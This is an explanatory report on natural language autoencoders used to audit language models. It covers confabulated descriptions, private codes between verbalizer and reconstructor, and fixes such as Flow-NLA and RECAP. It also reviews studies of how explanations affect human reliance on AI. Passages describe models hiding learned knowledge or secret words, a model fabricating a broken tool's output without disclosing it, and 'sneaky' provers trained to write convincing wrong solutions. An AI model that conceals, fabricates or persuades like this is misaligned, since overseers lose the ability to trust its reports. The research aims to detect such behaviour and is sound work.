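The researchers also knew which layer to examine. They placed the NLA near the middle of the model because Lindsey and colleagues had found features for reward model biases there. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connects them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and training an NLA for every layer would be expensive.

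In Li and colleagues' tests on invented people, verbalizers seemed able to report only facts they had learned themselves, and the same may be true here. The researchers did not train this NLA on the Oxford documents, but they built it from a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. Its account of the paper may therefore have come from its own weights instead of the activations. This hardly matters to the auditor, since either way the NLA has revealed something that the model has learned and conceals. It would matter to someone who wanted to know whether that knowledge influenced a particular answer.

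### True themes and invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. To measure how often, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the descriptions into claims about the text and judged whether each was true. General claims about the theme were right about 64% of the time, and specific details such as quotations or numbers about 24%, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the dynasty but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Most false claims were at least related to the subject.

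The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and put little trust in any single statement. They trusted a claim more if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because such claims were true more often. This made repeated mentions of Russian stronger evidence than a single mention would have been.

The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose. Šekrst and Geld's explanation is that the reconstructor only needs to identify which row of activations a description refers to, and a description can make that possible without being accurate. Suppose an NLA describes the activations of the screening model in the hiring example as "a man's logistics résumé, about to be rejected because he has never led a team". If everything up to "rejected" is enough to reconstruct the activations, the stated reason,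 which is the only part the applicant doesn't already know, can be false without any loss of reward.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reward favours truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if the reward depended on whether a claim was close to the subject and not on whether it was true. The differences were also too noisy to be much use for checking individual claims.

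*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the same idea on an NLA for an open model. The NLA's reconstructor matched the activations to the correct description every time when the alternatives described other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it matched them to the original 60.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The sample was small enough that the true figure could be 50%.

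All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Claims about what the model is doing or intends are harder to check, and nobody has measured how often they are false. Anthropic advises treating descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by another method. Šekrst and Geld object that this works best where it is least needed. Ordinary behaviour is easy to test with attribution graphs and edited prompts, but there may be no second method for detecting a hidden motive in a real model. This is a serious problem for claims about test awareness, but less so for the answers in Russian, where the hypothesis was about the training data and the researchers could check it.

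### The cost of reading everything

The NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation row it describes. Describing a 1,000-token job application at a single layer would therefore take 500,000 tokens, and a 10,000-token transcript would take five million. The researchers consider it impractical to describe much longer transcripts in full. Auditors often work with transcripts longer than 10,000 tokens, so they have to choose which parts to examine and can miss things, as the blackmail test showed. Anthropic also rules out using NLAs for large-scale monitoring of a model during training.

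Training is expensive too, because it involves reinforcement learning with two full language models. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Anthropic has published the code and several trained NLAs for open models, so an employer who used one of those models would not have to pay for the training.

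He might still learn less from it than from a linear probe, a simpler tool trained to answer one fixed question. Chalnev compared his verbalizer with probes like the one in Li and colleagues' tests. On short biographies, a probe on the last token's activations identified the person's gender 81% of the time, while GPT-5 identified it 61% of the time from the verbalizer's description of the same activations. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit of the answer every time, while the descriptions contained it about half the time and never gave the full answer. Chalnev's verbalizer was much smaller than Anthropic's and trained on less data, so a better one might close part of the gap. But an employer who already suspects that his model reacts to an applicant's sex would do better to train a probe for it and then intervene on the activations, as Karvonen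 and Marks did.

Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently when a certain phrase appears. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The researchers say this has not hindered their audits so far, but an NLA's descriptions would not show that it had missed something for this reason.

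## The explainer trained on false descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) passes its own test if the reconstructor can rebuild a row of activations from the verbalizer's description. The description doesn't have to be true for this to work. Suppose a target model reads four texts, each of which produces a different row of two activations, and the verbalizer has a fixed sentence for each row:

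| Subject of the text | Activations | Description |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0) | "The text is about baking." |
| baking | (0, 1) | "The text is about tax." |
| tax | (−1, 0) | "The text is about chess." |
| chess | (0, −1) | "The text is about dogs." |

The reconstructor has learned to return (1, 0) when given the description that the text is about baking, (0, 1) when given the description that it is about tax, and so on. Every description is false, but the reconstructor rebuilds every row exactly, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1, the same as it would be with four true descriptions.

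Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, but these checks would not reveal this one. A reconstructor that works in both English and French would map "a text about bread and cakes", or its French translation, to the same row as the sentence about baking, which is the row for dogs. The checks can show that the reconstructor's output depends on what the words mean, but not that the words fit the text.

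The training of a real NLA does favor true descriptions to some extent. Its reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model, so reading about dogs probably puts it in a state similar to the target's state on a text about dogs. It would have to learn a false code from scratch. Experiments are needed to find out whether this initial advantage is enough to keep the descriptions true.

### Two NLAs for one model

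*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that tests this directly. An NLA normally first learns from summaries in which Claude guesses what the target is thinking about. Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's published code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One learned from ordinary summaries. For the other, they told Claude to pick out the most important features of each text and write something related to them but completely false. For example, one text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, and Claude's summary said the art originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

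Both NLAs then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewards only reconstruction. Afterwards, Claude Opus 4.8 split their descriptions of 1,000 new texts into individual claims and checked each claim against the text, giving partial credit to claims that were partly right.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
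| Claims judged true before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the first, though only about one in 140 of its claims was true. Reinforcement learning made the second NLA's descriptions very slightly more truthful, but it removed almost two thirds of the ordinary NLA's true claims. FVE can therefore improve while descriptions become either more or less truthful.

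Zhang and Turner call the true claims "plausible", because "true" might suggest that a claim is also true of the model's computation, which they could not check. Elsewhere in this field, "plausible" means convincing to people, and many of the false claims were plausible in that sense too.

### Why Carthage disappeared and the false claims did not

Reinforcement learning can remove some of what an NLA learns from Claude's summaries. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a refrain of the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions, but stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total.

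They then had Claude include a love of Carthage in its summaries, for instance by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. This was harder to remove because it was part of the description. Even so, only 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for the city.

A description can have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every text uses up some of them without helping the reconstructor tell one row from another, so training removes it. The false sentences in the toy code are different for each text, so they are exactly as useful to the reconstructor as true ones. The Carthage runs suggest that Claude's opinions will not leak into the descriptions, but they provide little evidence about false claims that vary with the text.

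The experiment still doesn't prove that the reconstructor relied on the false claims. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of a text correctly, even when told to lie, and the NLA trained on its false summaries usually got the last token right as well. Earlier work had found that the passage about the last token matters far more for reconstruction than the rest of a description. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on that passage alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. So most of the useful information may have come from the accurate quotation. The other possibility they suggest is that the false claims vary with the text in some regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in the toy code.

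The target was a small, fairly old model, and the training set had 20,000 documents. Anthropic had used 100,000 and reached an FVE of 0.75. Larger NLAs may be more truthful. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 got about 64% of general themes right, with an FVE of only 0.61. The two FVEs are hard to compare because the models differ, but no one could have told from them which NLA was more truthful.

### More invention as reconstruction improves

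Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found the same trend. As the FVE rose, so did an index of unsupported claims and bad writing, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it.

One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming up, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

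These descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text's topic, tense and similar properties, and picked the real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The figure for unsupported claims may also somewhat overstate how often the descriptions were wrong, because Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the text. A correct statement about what the model was planning could therefore count as unsupported.

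Many of the details may not be in the activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released Qwen NLA to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect information in the activations, since a related check detected a topic known to be there only 28% of the time. But linear probes on the same activations also recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general subject. If a single row contains the subject of a text but few of its details, a verbalizer that writes detailed descriptions has to make up most of the details.

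Dingeto also found a code very close to the toy one, without planting any false descriptions. He trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace listings made by filling the blanks in a fixed template, so he knew exactly what was true. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. When he swapped in a reconstructor that had not been trained with that verbalizer, the share of these false statements that mattered for reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements mattered as much as before. One of the codes used a blank that came after the point where he had read the activations, so the target's activations could not have reflected what filled it.

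### From "trademark" to "copyright"

Denamganaï's reconstructor preferred original descriptions to versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. Denamganaï also tested whether an altered description still points to the right activations. One description, for example, made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" made that claim false and left the other eight unchanged. The reconstructor had to match each description to one of 40 rows of activations from different conversations. It was right 94.9% of the time with altered descriptions and 95.0% with the originals.

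The reason seems to be that the reconstructor responds mainly to how much of the wording changes, and hardly at all to whether the result is true. On average, a false claim turned the rebuilt row 0.06 degrees further from the real one. Swapping a single word without regard to truth had about the same effect, 0.05 degrees. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim but changed more words, turned it 1.78 degrees further, about 30 times as much as a false claim. A description of another conversation turned it almost 24 degrees further.

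Denamganaï had expected to find a private code like the ones in Dingeto's small NLAs, but he didn't. When an outside model reworded the descriptions, the typical damage was 2.1% of the damage from substituting a description from another conversation.

But he had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found no support in the text for 92.6% of the claims in descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the model he used. If "trademark" was already wrong, replacing it with "copyright" swaps one mistake for another, and no reconstructor could be expected to work better with the first. Such cases would pull the 60.2% towards 50%. The experiment also covered only 40 conversations and one NLA.

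### Picking out an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better training of the same kind can't remove this problem, because a description only has to identify the activations for them to be reconstructed. In one of their examples, the first half of a description identifies the activations by words like "sorry", and the second half describes them as the model's decision to soften bad news. If the second half instead described them as an estimate of the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstructed activations. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a man well enough for the police to pick him out without knowing what he did that night.

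One objection comes from Anthropic's own experiments. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, the rebuilt activations changed enough to alter the target's behaviour, so the characterising words do sometimes matter. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that such words raise the score by moving the row to the right place, whether or not they describe its role correctly, and that only the target's behaviour showed the edit had worked.

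They propose making that experiment a routine check. Someone edits the characterising half of a description and rebuilds the activations from the original and edited versions. If the results match, the reconstruction score gives that half no support, and the reader should treat it as unverified. If they differ, the difference can be added to the target's activations to test whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. Descriptions would also list the two halves separately, and the amount of checking would depend on how serious a mistake would be.

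This seems sensible, but it could verify very few claims. In Denamganaï's measurements, replacing one token moved the rebuilt row by 1.6 degrees, when that row was already 22 degrees from the real one. If claims about what a state does have similarly small effects on the rebuilt row, most would fail the first step even when true.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues attribute some of the invention to the standard reward, which can give no credit for a description that is true but incomplete. Suppose the toy code's four rows are equally likely, and the verbalizer truthfully writes that the text is about either dogs or tax. The reconstructor has to return a single row of length 1. If it returns (1, 0), the squared error is 0 for dogs and 4 for tax, or 2 on average. If it returns (0, 1), the error is 2 either way. The average error would also be 2 without any description, so the verbalizer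 gets no reward for ruling out half of the possibilities.

In general, if μ is the average of the rows that fit a description, the smallest possible average error is

2 − 2 · |μ|

The rows for dogs and tax average to (0, 0), and so do all four rows together, so the formula gives 2 in both cases.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also shows the reconstructor a noisy copy of the row:

*x* = *a* · *h* + *b* · noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

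The reconstructor must use the description to separate the row *h* from the noise. Suppose the real row is the one for dogs, but the noise has moved it to (0.6, 0.6), halfway between dogs and baking. The description "dogs or tax" now rules out baking, so the reconstructor's estimate improves and the verbalizer earns a higher reward. Training averages over many noise levels, from almost no noise to almost pure noise.

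The share of claims that had no support in the text or contradicted it was lower in all three models:

| Target model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those from standard training. For instance, a reader who saw only the description correctly answered 80.3% of the questions about Qwen's texts with Flow-NLA and 79.7% with standard training. But Flow-NLA mostly prevents false claims from increasing during training, and well over half the claims remain unsupported. It also doesn't reward truth itself. The toy code would still get a perfect score, because each of its false sentences rules out every row but one.

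#### Paying for true claims

A more direct approach is to have a language model check the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps. They then trained them for 50 more steps, rewarding claims that a judge model could verify from the text and penalising those it could refute. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLAs became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

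Longer use of this reward backfired. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false claims. The judge also has only the text to go by, so it can correct the name of a singer but not a mistaken account of why the model did something. (An unreviewed post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports success with a cruder fact-checking reward that looks only for exact matches.)

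Some of Bazzani and Mossing's results are unfavorable to the NLA, which Mossing helped develop. They ran a range of tests during training, and scores on all of them improved dramatically in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model was trained to hide. But they got worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and at revealing when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. The researchers suggest that information more useful for rebuilding the row may displace information useful to an auditor from the description. If so, an auditor might be better off with an NLA from an earlier stage of training, despite its lower FVE.

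The same tests include some of the better evidence that NLAs reveal more than a model's own answers can. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. This advantage may be limited to weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less room for an NLA to improve its answers.

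They also tried to reduce the work of reading long transcripts by having the NLA describe an average of many activations. In one test, a tool Qwen was supposed to use was broken, and Qwen made up the result without disclosing it. The descriptions then contained phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging made the fabrication easier to detect because most tokens in the made-up passage carried the same information, as long as the average included only tokens from that passage. But averaging hid the secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

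A secret word is a good test case because researchers know the right answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had NLAs describe how the activations of secret-keeping models differ from those of the models they came from. They recovered the word for most of the secret-keeping models. They also found that an NLA can often be reused, without retraining, on lightly adapted versions of its target. This would help the employer in the hiring example, whose supplier might have adapted an open model for screening.

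#### Training the target model

Dingeto left the NLA's reward alone and changed the target. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target's training, each of which has to read a chosen piece of information from the activations. The target then minimises

loss = language-modelling loss + *w* · prediction loss

where *w* sets how much the predictions count. The target is therefore under pressure to keep the chosen information in a form that is easy to read.

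With RECAP, new NLAs stated the chosen information correctly nearly every time on the template texts. The private codes disappeared, and the target predicted text about as well as before. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Linear probes could reliably detect whether particular words had occurred in the text, but a new verbalizer stated this information correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with close to zero without RECAP.

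The probes may be the more useful part. Dingeto edited descriptions to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. A probe on the RECAP model still scored true claims above false ones in 95% of comparisons, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. But someone has to choose the information before training the target, so RECAP can't help with a model that already exists or a cause that nobody thought of.

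### Whether the influence changed the answer

Even if a description correctly mentions an influence on the model and the answer the model is about to give, an auditor still needs to know whether the answer would have been different without that influence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested two released NLAs on this question. He asked the target models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a sentence claiming that most people had chosen option C. He counted a model as swayed if its answer moved to the suggested option.

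Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLAs' descriptions. Its scores give the chance that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test, where a fictional person stated a preference, the classifier scored 0.814 at identifying the option the pressure favoured and 0.992 at identifying the option the model chose. It scored only 0.601 at identifying whether the model had been swayed, compared with 0.616 from knowing the model's answer alone.

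The activations contained more information about whether the model had been swayed than the descriptions did. When the pressure came from a supposed survey, a linear probe on the activations scored 0.859 at detecting this, and the descriptions scored 0.577. The gap was much smaller when the pressure came from the fictional person.

Sood argues that reconstruction never rewarded the missing information. To test this, he added a sentence to each description stating that the pressure had, or had not, changed the answer. The true version helped the reconstructor no more than the false one. But he ran this test on a different set of questions, about users' opinions, where the descriptions had predicted swayed answers fairly well, with scores between 0.829 and 0.920. That makes the set an odd choice for testing why information was missing, although it had only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier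 may have picked up on similar wording. The study is self-published and covers only two fairly small NLAs. Its classifier counts words, so a careful human reader might have found more.

Karvonen and colleagues' experiments with edited prompts provide stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 was no better at predicting whether an edit would change a model's behaviour when it could consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

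The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but it rarely connected them. Of the edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% had NLA descriptions that explicitly stated that one caused the other. Opus had to guess from hints, such as a concept appearing close to where the behaviour occurred, and these misled it about as often as they helped.

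Bazzani and Mossing had the same difficulty with misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. None of their improvements helped an NLA reveal whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Sood's probe suggests that activations sometimes contain a fair amount of it, at least when the pressure comes from a supposed survey. An employer could train such a probe to flag decisions that an applicant's sex had swayed. To get training examples, the employer would have to run the model on many applications with the sex changed, which would already show whether sex had swayed the decisions about those applicants.

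## Whether people decide better when given an explanation

Computers did most of the grading in the last few sections, by comparing explanations with texts, activations or a model's later answers. These comparisons don't show whether an explanation helps a person decide. In the hiring example, a recruiter might see the model's "No" and its reason, then accept or overrule the answer. The explanation helps her if it leads her to overrule more of the wrong answers without overruling more of the right ones.

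Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in these experiments the AI was more accurate alone than when people used its help. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The participants would have done best to accept every answer the AI gave, so such an experiment can't show whether explanations help people find an AI's mistakes.

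Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had identified as influential. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that the researchers had adapted from a textbook or written themselves.

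People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Adding LIME's highlights brought this to 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people accept it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

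### The same accuracy with different mistakes

These effects can cancel out, as an invented example shows. The screening model advises a recruiter on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. The only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", so overruling wrong advice always produces the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 |
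| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All advice accepted | 78 | 94 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

She decides correctly when she accepts right advice or overrules wrong advice, which happens 70 + 12 = 82 times without explanations and 78 + 4 = 82 times with them. She makes 18 mistakes either way, but the number that come from accepting the model's wrong advice rises from 8 without explanations to 16 with them. If the model's mistakes mainly affect one group of applicants, that group is worse off with explanations, even though her accuracy hasn't changed.

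On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants, who learned after each review whether they had been right, may have come to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried adding an argument for the AI's second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer, and this method gives no warning when the AI is confident and wrong. On the beer reviews, though, 70% of participants who saw these explanations, written by an expert, found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. An employer who asks recruiters whether the explanations help them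 could therefore get a misleading answer.

### Models that people can see into

Rudin recommended models simple enough for people to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested how much this helps by varying the number of features in a model and whether people could see how it worked. People who could see a simple model were better at predicting its output, but seeing inside a model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. For an experiment on house prices from this work, Bansal and colleagues report an average error of $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone. On average, people made the model's estimates less accurate by changing them.

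People find even a readable model harder to follow when it has more steps. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what a model would predict and how the prediction would change if the input changed slightly. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

### Explanations written by language models

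Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, usually without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. Real chatbots had produced the answers in advance, so the researchers could control whether each was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

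Giving people sources increased their reliance on right answers less than giving them explanations did, but it reduced their reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. A model that writes more consistent explanations would remove this warning sign without necessarily being right more often.

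Longer explanations can also mislead people. Steyvers and colleagues report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that people had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" did lower their confidence, but these are useful only if the model uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong. The experiments used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

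*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation that people get from newer models. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each condition. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to science and maths problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. Four of the eight answers were right, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves.

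| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4, so judgments improved slightly overall. R1's full reasoning did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. Participants judged wrong answers best when they saw arguments for and against, but each condition had only about 100 judgments of wrong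 answers, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance. Even in the best conditions, participants judged only 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

The researchers also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of R1's full reasoning, even though another model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards.

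### An experiment in which explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit. Eighty students received ten LSAT questions along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The students with explanations accepted 89% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for those without. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5%, so the gain did not come from accepting more answers regardless of whether they were right. They still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

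The same researchers found that explanations did not help with visual puzzles, in which students work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one test, 27 students were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation. But the explanation raised their confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

The difference likely arises because students can check a verbal explanation of an LSAT question against the question's text, but to check one about a puzzle they have to translate the words back into shapes. Putting an explanation into words isn't enough, though, because students who saw the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study were right only 55.5% of the time. Those explanations were at most a few sentences long and may have given students too little to check. Cohen and colleagues used different AI models for the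 two tasks and had only 20 students in each condition, so their study can't establish which factor made the difference.

The LSAT explanations helped students find the right answer, whether or not they described how ChatGPT-5 had found it. Similarly, if the model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is that he has never led a team, the recruiter can check his résumé and overrule the model if he has. But if the statement is true and the model actually rejected him because of his sex, checking the résumé will not reveal the real reason.

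### Training a model to write solutions people can check

If explanations help most when the reader can check them, developers could train models to write explanations that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually hard to understand. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

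The researchers then trained two models together. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a model from the same family trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, judges them. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The verifier receives correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover writes new solutions, either in a "helpful" role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, or in a "sneaky" role, which rewards incorrect ones that do.
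3. Some of these solutions go into the training data for a new verifier, so that the same tricks no longer work on it.

The reward depends on how a solution compares with others for the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives three solutions scores of 5, 3 and 1. The first is 2 above the average of 3. In the helpful role, it earns 2 points if it is correct and loses 2 if it is not. In the sneaky role, it earns 2 points if it is incorrect and loses 2 if it is correct. The other two are not above average, so each loses 1 point whether or not it is correct. The prover therefore has to convince the verifier in both roles.

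The errors in the sneaky solutions became harder to spot. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The correct answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to see that Shawna's age is wrong.

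Successive rounds of training against the small verifier also helped people judge the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as on solutions from before the training, even though the prover now solved many more problems. They became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

The helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as that of the model trained purely for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final figures as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. The method also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and when it was far smaller than in the main experiment, training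 became unstable.

Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss by dividing the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver learns only to solve the problems. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them, and has to keep the same final answers. In tests with a small Llama model, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the original way. That prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

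They call the translator "faithful" because it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but a translation can keep the answer and still give completely different reasoning for it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise say that a legible solution lets people verify the answer, regardless of how the prover reasoned. That may be all people need for a maths problem, but the rejected applicant needs the model's actual reason, and this training does not reward giving it. The training also needs problems with known answers, and there is no answer key for which applicants an employer should invite.

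### Readers who can test an explanation

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were crowd workers, students or contractors who had to judge an answer from what was on the screen, whereas an expert auditor can also rerun the model. None of the experiments tested professional auditors, but Palod and colleagues compared participants by how well they knew each problem. When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 47% of the answers correctly without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. When they knew the solution at once, they judged 80% correctly without an explanation, and none of the explanations improved on this. Some of these figures rest on very few judgments.

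However, knowing the subject doesn't tell people how the model works, so even an experienced recruiter can't tell why it rejected an applicant. Technical training doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust either. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much, but the students in the wolf experiment, who had taken a machine learning course, mostly stopped trusting the classifier.

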